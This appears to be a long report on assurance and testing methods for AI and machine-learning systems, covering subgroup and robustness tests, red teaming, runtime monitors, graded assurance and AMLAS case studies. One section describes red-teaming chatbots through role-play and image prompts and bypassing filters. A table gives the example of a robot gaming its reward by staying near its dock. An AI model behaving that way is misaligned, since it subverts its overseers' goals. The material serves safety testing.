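| Children | 891 of 900 (99%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 961 of 1,000 (96.1%) |
| Everyone | 7,425 of 7,500 (99%) | 2,398 of 2,500 (95.9%) | 9,823 of 10,000 (98.2%) |

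The overall score of 98.2% comfortably meets the target. The detector also passes if the team splits the results by age alone or by light alone. Only splitting by both shows that it misses three in ten children at night. These children make up 1% of the test set, so the overall score would still be 97.5% if the detector missed every one of them.

The team cannot check every combination, because ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups and most of them would contain hardly any examples. The workshop helps the team choose which groups to check. If somebody there asked about children walking home from school in winter, the team would know to check that group and collect more images for it.

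Someone also has to decide what to do about a gap between groups. The Cross-Government Testing Community's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the UK government's 2025 testing framework, gives the example of a model that misses 5% of cases in one group and 9% in another. It asks technical staff to review such results with policy or legal staff, and calls for a deliberate sign-off, with reasons, for any gap that remains.

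### Robustness tests

In a robustness test, the team takes inputs that the model handles well, changes them by measured amounts, and records how much change makes performance unacceptable. The team might darken a photograph, add noise to a recording, or misspell words in a question.

Some of these tests need no labels. The Cross-Government Testing Community suggests changing the brightness of a medical image by 5% and checking that the model's prediction does not change radically. The tester only compares two predictions, so a team can use thousands of unlabelled images from its own cameras. But a detector that misses a child in both the original image and the darker one would pass, so the team also has to measure accuracy.

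As with the fog test in AMLAS, the team also has to compare the levels it tested with real conditions.

Robustness tests are also easy to repeat after the data or the model changes. The Australian government's *Evaluate* advises thorough regression testing at that point, which means rerunning earlier tests to check that nothing has broken. A supplier may update a hosted model without much notice, so its customers should keep a fixed set of tests and run them regularly.

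### Red teaming

In red teaming, people try to make a system produce harmful results. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, divides the work into four stages: assembling a team and setting objectives, attacking the model with prompts, analysing the outputs, and acting on the findings.

Ofcom illustrates the stages with a fictional social media service that has many child users and wants to add a chatbot. The testers look for content that promotes eating disorders. They write prompts as different children, including one who has an eating disorder, and use a language model to produce variations until they have 10,000. They then calculate the attack success rate, the share of prompts that produced the harmful content. The chatbot is weaker on images than on text, and especially weak when a prompt asks it to play a role. The service adds filters for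 both problems before launching the chatbot.

Ofcom's illustrative estimate for a red-teaming exercise is 143 person-days, but the size of these exercises varies widely. Ofcom also counts one person checking for a handful of harms as red teaming, while Meta used 350 people to test its Llama 2 model. Technical expertise helps less than one might expect. When Snap paid outside hackers for each weakness they found in its image tools and chatbot, many of them knew little about AI and got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

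An attack success rate of 3% does not mean that 3% of ordinary conversations will go wrong, because the testers chose prompts they expected to cause trouble. A different team with different prompts would get a different figure.

CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that people often take a promise to red-team a model as an assurance that the model will be safe. It adds that testers usually examine a model in isolation, so they miss failures that arise when an app connects it to a search engine or another service. Ready-made tools save time, but CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* notes that a tool with a fixed set of prompts also fixes the threat model, the assumptions about who will attack and how.

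Ofcom also heard from experts that some firms skip the last stage because they are eager to launch. Their users are then still exposed to the weaknesses the firms found.

### Runtime monitors with a safe fallback

A monitor can prevent harm from a fault that nobody found before release. The team chooses what to measure while the system is running, sets a limit for each measurement, and decides what the system will do when a measurement crosses its limit. The team then triggers that response on purpose to check that it works.

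The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* gives the example of a medical system that stops recommending diagnoses if its confidence falls below 85% or its error rate rises above 2%. Confidence is available immediately, but a model can assign high confidence to a wrong diagnosis. The error rate is more informative, but the hospital can calculate it only once it has the correct diagnoses, which may take weeks.

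Setting the limits takes experience and past data. If they are too strict, constant false alarms disrupt the service, and if they are too loose, real failures get through. A model that gets slowly worse may never cross a limit. The monitor is also one more piece of software that can fail.

The fallback deserves as much thought as the monitor. Switching off a pedestrian detector in a car travelling at 60 miles per hour is unsafe unless something else takes over. In a hospital the fallback is usually a clinician, but the Cross-Government Testing Community warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to take over. It suggests measuring how long a complete shutdown takes, which a team can do in a drill.

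### Model and system cards

A model card is a short, structured description of a model. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Cards* lists the usual contents as intended uses, performance for different groups and conditions, training data, evaluation methods and limitations. A system card covers the whole product, including its filters and the people who supervise it. To write either card, the team collects its test results, states which uses it does and does not support, and has someone else check the draft. The team then updates the card with every release.

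Cards matter most when one company builds a model and another uses it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) points out that documentation helps the companies and people who use a system understand how it works and what risks it carries. If a detector's card gives results only for daylight, a carmaker knows it has to test the detector at night before relying on it. The developer benefits too, because a blank entry under "performance at night" makes the missing test obvious.

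A card's value depends on the work and honesty behind it. The Alan Turing Institute notes that companies may leave out information to protect a competitive advantage or avoid liability, and that cards quickly go out of date when developers retrain their models.

### Staged release and incident logs

A staged release starts with a small group of users and expands only if things go well. Before the release starts, the team decides what would make them stop it. During each stage, they log every incident, how serious it was, and how long it took to notice and fix.

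In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) describes how a flawed configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The company found the flaw within hours, but people had to restart many of the machines by hand, and the damage exceeded $5 billion. Shaw uses the case to argue that developers should check data as carefully as code. It is also a good argument for sending an update to a few thousand machines before releasing it to the rest.

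CSET suggests using controlled releases alongside red teaming because real users do things that testers do not think of. Those users bear the risk, so the technique suits harms that the team can quickly reverse and is a poor way to test whether a car stops for children. Small pilots also miss rare problems. A pilot with 500 uses has about a 95% chance of never showing a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

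### Where a small organisation should begin

CSET advises small organisations to make several decisions before any testing. They should first assess honestly whether they are ready for AI, and CSET does not consider it a failure to conclude that they are not. If they are ready, they should choose a narrow use that solves an existing problem and consider alternatives without AI. They should then give the system access only to the data it needs, limit the actions it can take, keep meaningful human oversight, and start with a pilot.

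CSET then sets three priorities for protection:

- **Data:** read the supplier's terms to find out how it will use the organisation's data, and stop staff from sending it sensitive information.
- **Infrastructure:** separate the AI system from other systems and restrict who can reach it.
- **Testing:** find out how the supplier tested the model, then check its claims independently under realistic and stressful conditions, including tests for bias.

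It makes sense to limit the system before testing it. An assistant that can draft a refund but not issue one has fewer ways to cause harm, so there is less to test, and the restriction may have almost no downside. CSET also sees advantages in being a small organization, since managers who know their staff and customers personally can hear about problems sooner and respond faster.

This advice is mainly for organisations that use AI for tasks such as customer service, drafting and coding. It does not include a hazard workshop. A small company that makes a medical device or part of a vehicle should add one at the start, because it cannot choose sensible limits until it knows what could hurt someone.

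### Matching tests to the type of system

The UK government's testing framework for public bodies has nine modules, including data checks, bias tests, robustness tests and monitoring. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), the official announcement, says that "Not every project needs every test." Teams choose tests according to the level of risk, the use and the type of system, an approach that would suit other organisations too.

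| Type of system | What testing concentrates on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Whether the rules are correct and complete | If people qualify with an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000, test cases that meet both conditions, one or neither, and an income of exactly £20,000 |
| Machine learning | Data quality, accuracy on new data and bias | Count which categories the model confuses with one another |
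| Generative | Factual accuracy, harmful content and unpredictable behaviour | Ask for a one-sentence summary of an article and check that it is factual and concise |
| Agents that act on their own | Safe behaviour in new situations, human override and attempts to game the goal | Reward a robot for a clean floor and check that it cleans, instead of staying near its charging dock to exploit the scoring |

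A team can use this to decide which of the seven techniques to drop. A simple rule-based system may not need elaborate attacks. The Cross-Government Testing Community considers continuous monitoring and periodic retesting crucial for an agent. The framework does not specify how much testing is enough, and it leaves departments to adapt it to their own risks. The Ministry of Justice, in its *AI Governance Framework*, already refers its teams to the Testing Community's framework for testing requirements.

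### Why it is hard to choose

A team looking for techniques will find far too many. CSET's researchers counted 7,741 recommendations in 52 guidance documents and condensed them into 258. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) then gathered more than 1,200 resources on how to carry them out.

Catalogues make it easier to find a suitable technique. The Alan Turing Institute's *TEA Techniques Database* lets users filter techniques by goal, or answer guided questions and receive recommendations. To be included, a technique should produce evidence, such as a measurement or report, that could support a claim in an assurance case (a safety case extended to properties such as fairness). The institute's *Technique Evaluation* states that reviewers also consider how much expertise, computing power and data a technique needs. The OECD runs a similar catalogue of tools and metrics.

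Even with a good catalogue of techniques, a team cannot easily tell which ones are worth the money. Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made this the central challenge of her keynote to software engineers in July 2026. The field has no consistent, comparable descriptions of its techniques, so nobody can make a principled choice between those that examine different properties, at different stages and with different degrees of rigour. Ellis and colleagues had earlier reviewed methods for autonomous systems and also found no framework for comparing how thorough or effective they were.

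Shaw proposes a "field guide" that would describe every technique under the same headings:

- the properties it analyses
- the information and skill it requires
- its cost
- how well it scales and how much it covers
- how much confidence its results deserve
- the stage of development it is for

With such a guide, a team could choose the set of techniques that gives the most confidence within its budget, or find the cheapest set that gives the level of confidence it requires.

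A team with 20 working days might plan two for a workshop and five for subgroup tests, leaving 13 for either red teaming or a runtime monitor. It can estimate the days fairly well, but it has no figure for how much confidence either option would add. Even with such figures, it couldn't simply add them together, because two techniques may find the same faults. Shaw leaves both the guide and the selection method as open problems.

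Shaw also suggests recording what a team already knows in entries with four fields: the property, its value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. Entries for the detector's performance at night might include the required 95%, the 95.9% from the test set (high credibility), and a driver's impression that it struggles near schools (low credibility). A team can start doing this now, and it will at least avoid treating an opinion as a measurement.

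A full methodology solves only part of the selection problem. AMLAS specifies which activities to do, but it does not quantify how much confidence each one provides, and the team still has to decide how much verification data is enough.

### The trouble with borrowed techniques

Even a well-chosen technique can mislead people if a team uses it outside the process that gave its results meaning. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes this criticism of AI developers who borrow techniques from safety engineering and cybersecurity.

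Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, comes from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. By contrast, a detector that misses children at night does so because of its data or design, and will keep missing them until someone changes the data or design. Khlaaf adds that FMEA looks for defects in components, and that hardware engineers use it as part of an assessment of the whole system. On its own, it can easily miss hazards that arise when every component works as intended.

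Khlaaf has a similar objection to security threat scores. Security protects a system from its surroundings, while safety protects the surroundings from the system. A score for how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw is therefore a poor measure of the harm the system might do to an ordinary user.

"Red teaming" has taken on a different meaning in AI. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. A customer who hears that a model has been red teamed may therefore assume more rigour than the exercise had. Participants in a CSET workshop in December 2024 agreed that there were still no best practices for AI red teaming, which supports this part of the criticism.

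Most of these objections limit what a team can claim from the techniques, but the techniques are still useful. A team can use FMEA to list failures and ignore the likelihood scores. It can add a what-if study, which starts from situations and so is more likely to find hazards that involve several parts. It can also report exactly what its red team did, including the prompts used and the hours spent, so that readers can judge for themselves. Switching to a full risk assessment would still leave difficulties, since Khlaaf regards estimating the probability of AI failures as an open problem.

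Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a system's safety without defining the conditions in which it should work, and this objection applies to targeted techniques too. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements, not aircraft in general. A team that has not written down where its detector will operate has no reason to test it on children at night. For a narrow product, the team could write a first draft of that description in an afternoon, and should do so before the workshop.

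## The case for scaling assurance to risk

A developer can also use graded assurance, in which the severity and likelihood of harm determine how much evidence to gather and how rigorously to gather it. The level of assurance can change over time. For example, a company building a warehouse robot that uses a camera to detect people might hold a hazard workshop and run a few tests while the robot drives around an empty hall. It might then bring in outside testers when staff start working beside the robot, and finish a full safety case before selling it to hospitals.

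Assurance should scale with risk, because a full methodology is wasteful for a prototype that cannot hurt anyone and a handful of tests is too little for a robot that moves among patients. This is difficult because someone has to choose the level of assurance early, when the team knows least about what could go wrong.

### Grades in aviation software

Commercial aviation has graded its software for decades, currently under the DO-178C standard. Engineers assign each piece of software a level from A to E based on the worst that could happen to the aircraft if it failed. Each level has objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that tests cover every high-level requirement. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives at each level, and the last column below shows how many of them must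 be checked by someone other than the author of the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
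| D | Minor: for example, a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The biggest step is from D to C, which adds 36 objectives. Going from C to A adds only nine, but much of the extra rigour comes from independent checks, which six times as many objectives require at A as at C.

*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, states that a developer using the standard should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level.

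DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives makes software safe enough. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, writes out the argument that the standard leaves implicit. Even at Level D, the argument connects the system requirements to the software requirements and then to the finished code. It also covers planning, quality assurance and keeping track of versions. Level C adds more detailed requirements and the software design. A lower level therefore makes the argument less detailed but keeps the steps between system requirements and code, which a team loses if it runs only a fog test.

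Holloway and Graydon also observe that the whole argument depends on a separate safety process getting the system's requirements right. A team can't safely skimp on the analysis that sets the grade, because a mistake there puts all the later work at the wrong level.

### Why fixed levels suit machine learning badly

Standards for industrial machines use safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers estimate the risk from a failure, look up the level, and then look up which safety measures the level calls for. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue that a similar table of measures for each level of risk would work poorly for machine learning. Their paper comes from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, and is mainly about industrial machines.

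Adler and Klaes point out that these standards never state how effective the measures for software have to be. The standards contain target failure rates, but engineers apply them only to random hardware failures, not to software faults. Anyone trying to add machine-learning measures that are "as effective" as the existing ones would therefore have nothing to compare them with.

They also doubt that machine learning could meet the targets. SIL 4, the strictest level, allows one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 demands on a safety function. Models for common classification tasks misclassify between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. But a single wrong classification need not make the safety function fail, and many products do not need SIL 4, so this is a weaker objection than the missing measure of effectiveness.

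*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) checks a neural network that stops learning before release against the objectives of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, and concludes that such a network can meet every objective at Level D. Above that level, developers have to trace detailed requirements to the code that implements them, and nobody can say which of a network's weights implements which requirement.

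Other objectives become too easy to meet. From Level C upwards, developers have to show that their tests exercise the structure of the code, which helps to reveal unintended functions. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a study in which one randomly chosen input exercised 100% of a network's code. The code is the same simple arithmetic whatever the network has learned, so a developer could meet this objective with a single photograph and learn almost nothing. Their analysis was done only on paper, but it suggests that fixed levels work for machine learning when failures are minor and don't work when failures are serious.

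Adler and Klaes propose that each developer argue its own choice of measures in an assurance case. The argument would show that:

1. ordinary software could not reasonably do the model's job
2. the rest of the system limits the harm from the model's errors as far as is reasonably practicable
3. the team has made dangerous errors as rare as is reasonably practicable, and the rate that remains meets a target

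In the last step, the team needs to check both whether the model is reliable enough for the job and whether it can reasonably be improved. The best model anyone can build may still be too unreliable, and a model that meets its target may still have faults that the team could easily fix.

The ExamAI project's discussions with industry, insurers and standards bodies raised some drawbacks of this proposal. Two auditors may disagree about the same case. Few people know both safety engineering and data science, and suppliers may not want to reveal how their components work. Adler and Klaes concede that a checklist takes less reasoning, so it can be faster and cheaper. With levels, everyone knows in advance how much assurance is enough, and an assurance case gives up that convenience. A sensible compromise is to let the severity of harm determine how independent the checking must be, and to use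 the assurance case's argument to choose the measures.

### Asking less of the AI component

A team can reduce the evidence it needs about a model by making the system depend less on that model. AMLAS already allows this, since the detector's target can be lower when the system has a backup sensor.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue for placing as little trust as possible in AI parts. They start with the limits of testing. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about even. Airliners need a critical failure rate of around one in a billion hours, which would take about 115,000 years of testing to show. Engineers normally compensate for limited testing by understanding the design in detail, which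 they cannot yet do for a neural network.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a conventional component, a guard, to monitor the AI and override it when necessary. For example, an AI pilot might fly a drone that has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if the drone strays. For the hazard of leaving the airspace, the team then needs strong evidence about the guard but very little about the AI.

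A car is harder, because a guard cannot protect a pedestrian it doesn't know about, and it usually takes machine learning to find one. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs, including these:

- A guard checks the AI's decisions against the AI's own picture of the road. This gives no assurance, since a pedestrian the AI has missed is missing for the guard too.
- Two different AI systems contribute to one picture of the road, and a guard checks decisions against it. This gives weak assurance.
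- A conventional emergency brake with its own simple sensors backs up the AI. This can give strong assurance, but only against the accidents that braking prevents, and passengers may not put up with many sudden stops.
- The emergency brake backs up a car that also has the two AI systems and the guard. The assurance still comes from the brake, but the other parts reduce how often it has to act.

The last design resembles a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within limits and a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system has to be extremely reliable.

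A second AI system adds less protection if it fails in the same situations as the first. If two detectors each miss a person once in 10,000 times, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million times. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic, because some scenes are hard for any system. They cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian beneath a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the person several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such a scene. If just 1% of the first detector's misses come from scenes where the second also fails, both will fail together about once in a million times, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were unrelated. A team that lowers a detector's target because it has a backup should write down why it expects the two to fail in different situations.

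### A safety case for one part

A team can also write a proper safety case for one part of its work and leave the rest for later. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, do this for test data, because a model's score means little if the data behind it are bad. Their argument covers three properties of the data:

- the developers did not use the data to build the model
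- the data represent the situations in which the model will work
- the labels are correct

One worked example checks the labels on pictures of traffic signs. A statistical method picks out the pictures whose labels look wrong, and the team checks them and corrects any errors. The team works in Jupyter Notebook, a program that data scientists already use, which keeps text, code and results in one document. The notebook also records which versions of the model and data the team used, and includes a written conclusion about how the result supports the claim. An outside assessor can read the reasoning and rerun the code.

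A safety engineer can later add this work to a larger safety case, either as evidence for a single claim or as a whole branch. Jöckel and colleagues only illustrate their method and did not measure whether it saves time or finds more errors. They planned to connect it to the AMLAS tool but had not yet done so.

Anyone making a partial case has to state what it does not cover and what it assumes about everything outside its scope. Evidence that the test data are good, for example, does not show that the model performed well on them. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers. The supplier's argument that the detector works assumes that a worker's body heat is visible through their clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear. If the supplier does not write down this assumption, the factory will not know to do so.

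### A skeleton with its gaps marked

The warehouse team could instead sketch the whole argument at the start, with very little evidence in it, and mark what is missing. The hollow diamonds of Goal Structuring Notation do this, but a table works too. This one is invented:

| Claim | Evidence so far | Gap | Close the gap before |
|---|---|---|---|
| We know the main hazards | One workshop | Nobody from the night shift attended | Staff work near the robot |
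| The detector finds people reliably | 97% on 2,000 images | No images of people kneeling, and the developers have seen the test set | The robot runs without an escort |
| The robot stops in time after a detection | None | Braking tests with a full load | Staff work near the robot |
| A missed detection does not cause injury | The bumper stops the robot at walking pace | No tests at higher speeds | Anyone raises the speed limit |
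| The evidence stays valid after an update | None | No rule on what to retest | The first update |

The table takes an hour or two to write and gives the team most of the coherence of a full methodology, because it links each test result to a claim and makes claims without evidence hard to overlook. The last column matters most because it stops the team from postponing a gap forever. For example, a row can lack evidence while the hall is empty, but not once people enter.

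### How MITRE, the Pentagon and DNV scale the work

*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) describes a process from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. A team repeats four steps until it reaches the level of assurance it wants: discover what needs assurance, rank the risks, evaluate them, and manage them. Early rounds can be very light, such as having users try out a paper prototype. In MITRE's pilot studies, a team could stop after any step and still have something useful. For example, the first step produces a description of the system and its main assurance needs.

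One of the pilots was a hospital robot that finds a patient, measures their vital signs with a camera and enters the results in their medical record. The team was particularly concerned that the robot might mistake one patient for another or get lost. The team changed the software so that several unlikely failures would have to coincide before the robot could confuse two patients, and added an independent positioning system, similar to an indoor GPS. It then repeated the process and listed 58 risks for the completed system, some of them from the parts it had just added. After tests in simulation, on the robot and with people, the team judged the risks adequately controlled. It wrote plans for managing later changes but did not carry them out. The pilot shows that the process is workable, though MITRE was judging its own method and had no other method to compare it with.

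*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the US Defense Department's version, which has three phases: prepare for assurance, establish it and maintain it. Developers tailor the activities to the system's purpose, surroundings and possible effects. They build the assurance case gradually, with exploratory studies early on and realistic trials later, and the system moves on only when reviewers accept the case's top-level claim. The team can refer to documents from other processes that already contain the necessary information. Kapusta works at MITRE and co-wrote both papers, so the similarity between the two processes is not independent support for either.

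DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes how the Norwegian company, best known for certifying ships, concentrates effort where both uncertainty and potential impact are greatest. DO-178C, by contrast, bases effort only on how bad a failure would be. Considering uncertainty too makes sense for AI because a team may know far less about a new model than about a familiar brake. DNV also divides the safety case into modules, so that a change to one part does not reopen the whole case. DNV, which sells assurance services, says this avoids costly recertification and reduces rework, but it gives no figures.

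### Filing early evidence so that it lasts

Early work is much more useful later if the team keeps a few details with it. The warehouse team could file its evidence like this, with AMLAS and SACE in mind:

| Early work | What to keep with it | Where it fits later |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard workshop | Who came, what conditions they assumed, and which hazards they dismissed and why | SACE's hazardous scenarios, and the system requirements that AMLAS starts from |
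| Subgroup test | Versions of the model and data, where the images came from, and the reason for the target | AMLAS model requirements and test results |
| Robustness test | The range tested and how it compares with the real warehouse | AMLAS robustness requirements and verification |
| Training the model | Which data and models the developers rejected, and why | AMLAS data and development logs |
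| Runtime monitor | The limits, the reasons for them, and every occasion on which it acted | AMLAS deployment and SACE's plans for leaving the operating context |

A test score goes out of date when the model changes, but the list of hazards, the reason for a 95% target and the test code may still be valid. The team should therefore store them separately from the score.

Once developers have used test data, those data can never be unseen again, so a team should set some aside unused on the first day, even if it does not plan to use a full methodology. It should also keep a record of bad results. If a detector failed on people in dark clothing, for example, a later reviewer will want to know about the failure and what the team did about it.

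### When to move up

A lighter grade always rests on some fact about how people use the system. The team should write down that fact, and treat any decision to change it as the signal to do more. For the warehouse robot, the signals might be:

- **More autonomy.** If a supervisor no longer approves each route, the team loses a safeguard that may have justified a lower target for the detector.
- **A new operating context.** A hospital has children, glass doors and people who cannot step aside. DNV gives the similar example of an autonomous ship that enters new ports and meets unfamiliar objects.
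- **A change in how people behave.** Staff who used to keep clear of the robot may start to trust it and walk in front of it.
- **A larger fleet.** If a robot injures someone once in a million hours, 20 robots working 2,000 hours a year will cause one injury in 25 years. With 5,000 robots, there will be ten injuries every year.
- **A surprise.** An accident or near miss may reveal a hazard that nobody had listed, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the list.

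Some changes don't call for a higher grade. After retraining the detector on more images of the same warehouse, for example, the team may only need to repeat its tests and update the argument. Kapusta and colleagues have teams reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever a risk appears that they may not have anticipated. The team should move to a higher grade when a change makes harm more likely or more severe, or removes a safeguard. It also needs to start early, because gathering the evidence to use a system in a hospital takes longer than signing the hospital's contract.

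A good safety record can support a stronger claim only under certain conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, a period without failures lets them expect another about ten times as long. 10,000 hours of testing without a failure could then support a first year with 100,000 hours of use, and that year could support the next. The initial confidence has to come from understanding the design, so this works better for a conventional guard than for a neural network. It also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, so years without an accident in a warehouse are weak evidence about safety in a hospital.

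### When tailoring becomes an excuse

The main danger of scaling is that a team leaves something out because it is behind schedule or short of money, and calls this tailoring. Kapusta and colleagues do not prescribe acceptable levels of risk or particular test methods. A framework that covers everything from logistics software to drones needs that flexibility, but it allows developers to propose the standard they must then meet. Reviewers still have to accept the result, but a reviewer who wants the system quickly may not object.

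Scaling assurance to risk can also be circular. A team justifies a light assessment by saying that the risk is low, but it may believe this only because the assessment was light. The hospital robot's 58 risks came from a second pass over the completed system. A team that stopped after the first pass would have had a shorter list and could easily have felt safer.

DO-178C protects against this in two ways. The aircraft's safety assessment sets the level, so the software team cannot choose an easier one, and every objective at that level applies. A company with its own graded scheme can do the same. Someone not responsible for the delivery date should approve the grade, and the team should treat everything in that grade as compulsory unless it records an exception.

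Each exception should state which claim loses support, why that is acceptable, who agreed to it and when it expires. The reason has to be about risk. For example, a team could justify skipping an expensive collision study because the robot weighs three kilograms and moves at walking pace, both of which a reviewer can measure. A customer's March deadline would not justify skipping the study, because it has no bearing on whether the robot will hurt someone.

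## What happened when teams applied AMLAS

Four published applications show how AMLAS works in practice. They differ in how much of the methodology each team followed and how closely the team was connected to the people who wrote AMLAS.

| System | What the team did | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK, which brakes a simulated car for pedestrians | All six stages | Swedish researchers and engineering firms, with a workshop from AMLAS's developers |
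| A satellite system that sends wildfire alerts | All six stages | Two of AMLAS's authors and others |
| The AI Clinician, which suggests treatment for sepsis | Requirements, retraining and tests on past records | Doctors and AI researchers, including two of AMLAS's authors |
| A tool that helps pathologists find prostate cancer | A hazard analysis and safety case for use in hospital | Hospital staff, the tool's maker and two of AMLAS's authors |

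### An emergency brake on an empty road

SMIRK comes from a two-year project to build and publish a complete safety case for a machine-learning component in a car. Markus Borg and colleagues describe the project in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe it is the first full application of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors.

The system runs only in a simulator, and it decides whether to brake in five steps:

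1. A radar tracks an object ahead and calculates the time to a collision. If this is under four seconds, the system looks at the camera image.
2. A YOLO model looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. A second model checks whether the image resembles the training data. It compresses the image and tries to reconstruct it, and a poor reconstruction suggests something unfamiliar.
4. Simple rules reject absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
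5. If the pedestrian passes all these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The third step is meant to prevent needless braking. The team found in its hazard analysis that a driver can still brake if SMIRK fails to detect someone, but can do nothing if the car suddenly brakes by itself.

The team kept the operating context very narrow so that it could finish the safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

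Even so, the safety case was large. The team wrote 12 requirements for the component and 20 for its data, and the safety case includes all 34 of AMLAS's artefacts. AMLAS supplies six of these as argument patterns, and the team had to produce or gather the other 28. A wider operating context would make many of the documents longer but would not add to their number, so a team cannot shorten the list much by keeping its product simple.

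Some of this paperwork improved the specification. AMLAS calls for a check on the requirements, so reviewers from the partner organisations read the document separately and then went through it together. They added one requirement that the detector must find pedestrians of any size and another that it must find them whatever their appearance.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed pedestrians

The simulator had eight human figures. The developers trained the detector on three of them, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Engineers from a different company then tested it on three others: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The test images also included cubes and pyramids, which should not make the car brake.

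| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the detector failed one requirement because it produced 330 false positives in 158,066 images, about twice the limit. Roughly half were pyramids. The others were children whom the detector had found but located inaccurately, so braking for them would be correct. With the added check, there were 23 false positives, none of them shapes.

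The check also lost some real pedestrians. The detector missed 210 on its own and 2,972 with the check, which is 14 times as many, and all of the extra misses were within 50 metres of the car. The score fell from 96.1% to 94.4%, which still meets the 93% requirement. But the team calculated it by dividing detections by all the images, including about 5,900 with no pedestrian in them, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%.

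The team also published separate results for men, women and children. The only man in the test images was the construction worker, and he accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses. The training images contained no construction workers, and a check for unfamiliar inputs can reject unfamiliar people as well as pyramids. Each figure made the same movements, so the worker should appear in about a third of the close images. His miss rate within 50 metres would then be a little over 8%, which is above the 7% limit for pedestrians overall and hard to reconcile with the requirement about appearance. The team treated children as the most difficult group and confirmed that the requirements held for them, but it did not confirm this for the worker.

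The last row of the table also contains a discrepancy. The team's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but its verification results use a limit of 3%. The system's rate of 2.3% is within the 3% limit but exceeds the 1% set by the requirement.

Anyone can find these problems because the team published its requirements and its results by group, which is an advantage of a full safety case. But the team completed all six stages without mentioning the problems, so although a methodology can make a team produce the right evidence, someone still has to read it closely.

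### Two collisions in 25 scenarios

The team then tested the whole braking system. Six variables, such as the pedestrian's speed and direction, gave 2,430 combinations. The team reduced these to 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of values.

SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios, including four with the construction worker, so the missed images did not cause a failure here. It did not brake for shapes in any of 13 further scenarios. But the car hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h) and hardly slowed before the collision. In the other, the person started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about three.

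Both collisions count as passes because the test was whether SMIRK started to brake. This is a reasonable test of the detector, which cannot make the brakes stronger. Whether the collisions are acceptable depends on the whole car, and AMLAS leaves that judgment to the wider safety process.

### Prototypes, lawyers and 185 gigabytes

Before adopting AMLAS, the team had built a prototype without following any particular method. It could still use what it had learned, and found that prototyping sped up the later safety work. This supports starting with a lighter process and adding rigour later, although the team did not measure the time saved and warns that developers can rarely add safety on top of a complex system.

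The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what its scores meant. Newcomers found it hard to understand how a pedestrian the model had found could count as a false positive, which happens when the model's box doesn't overlap enough with the correct one. A company that adopts AMLAS should expect to train its staff in these details, because people who misread a score cannot judge whether it supports a claim.

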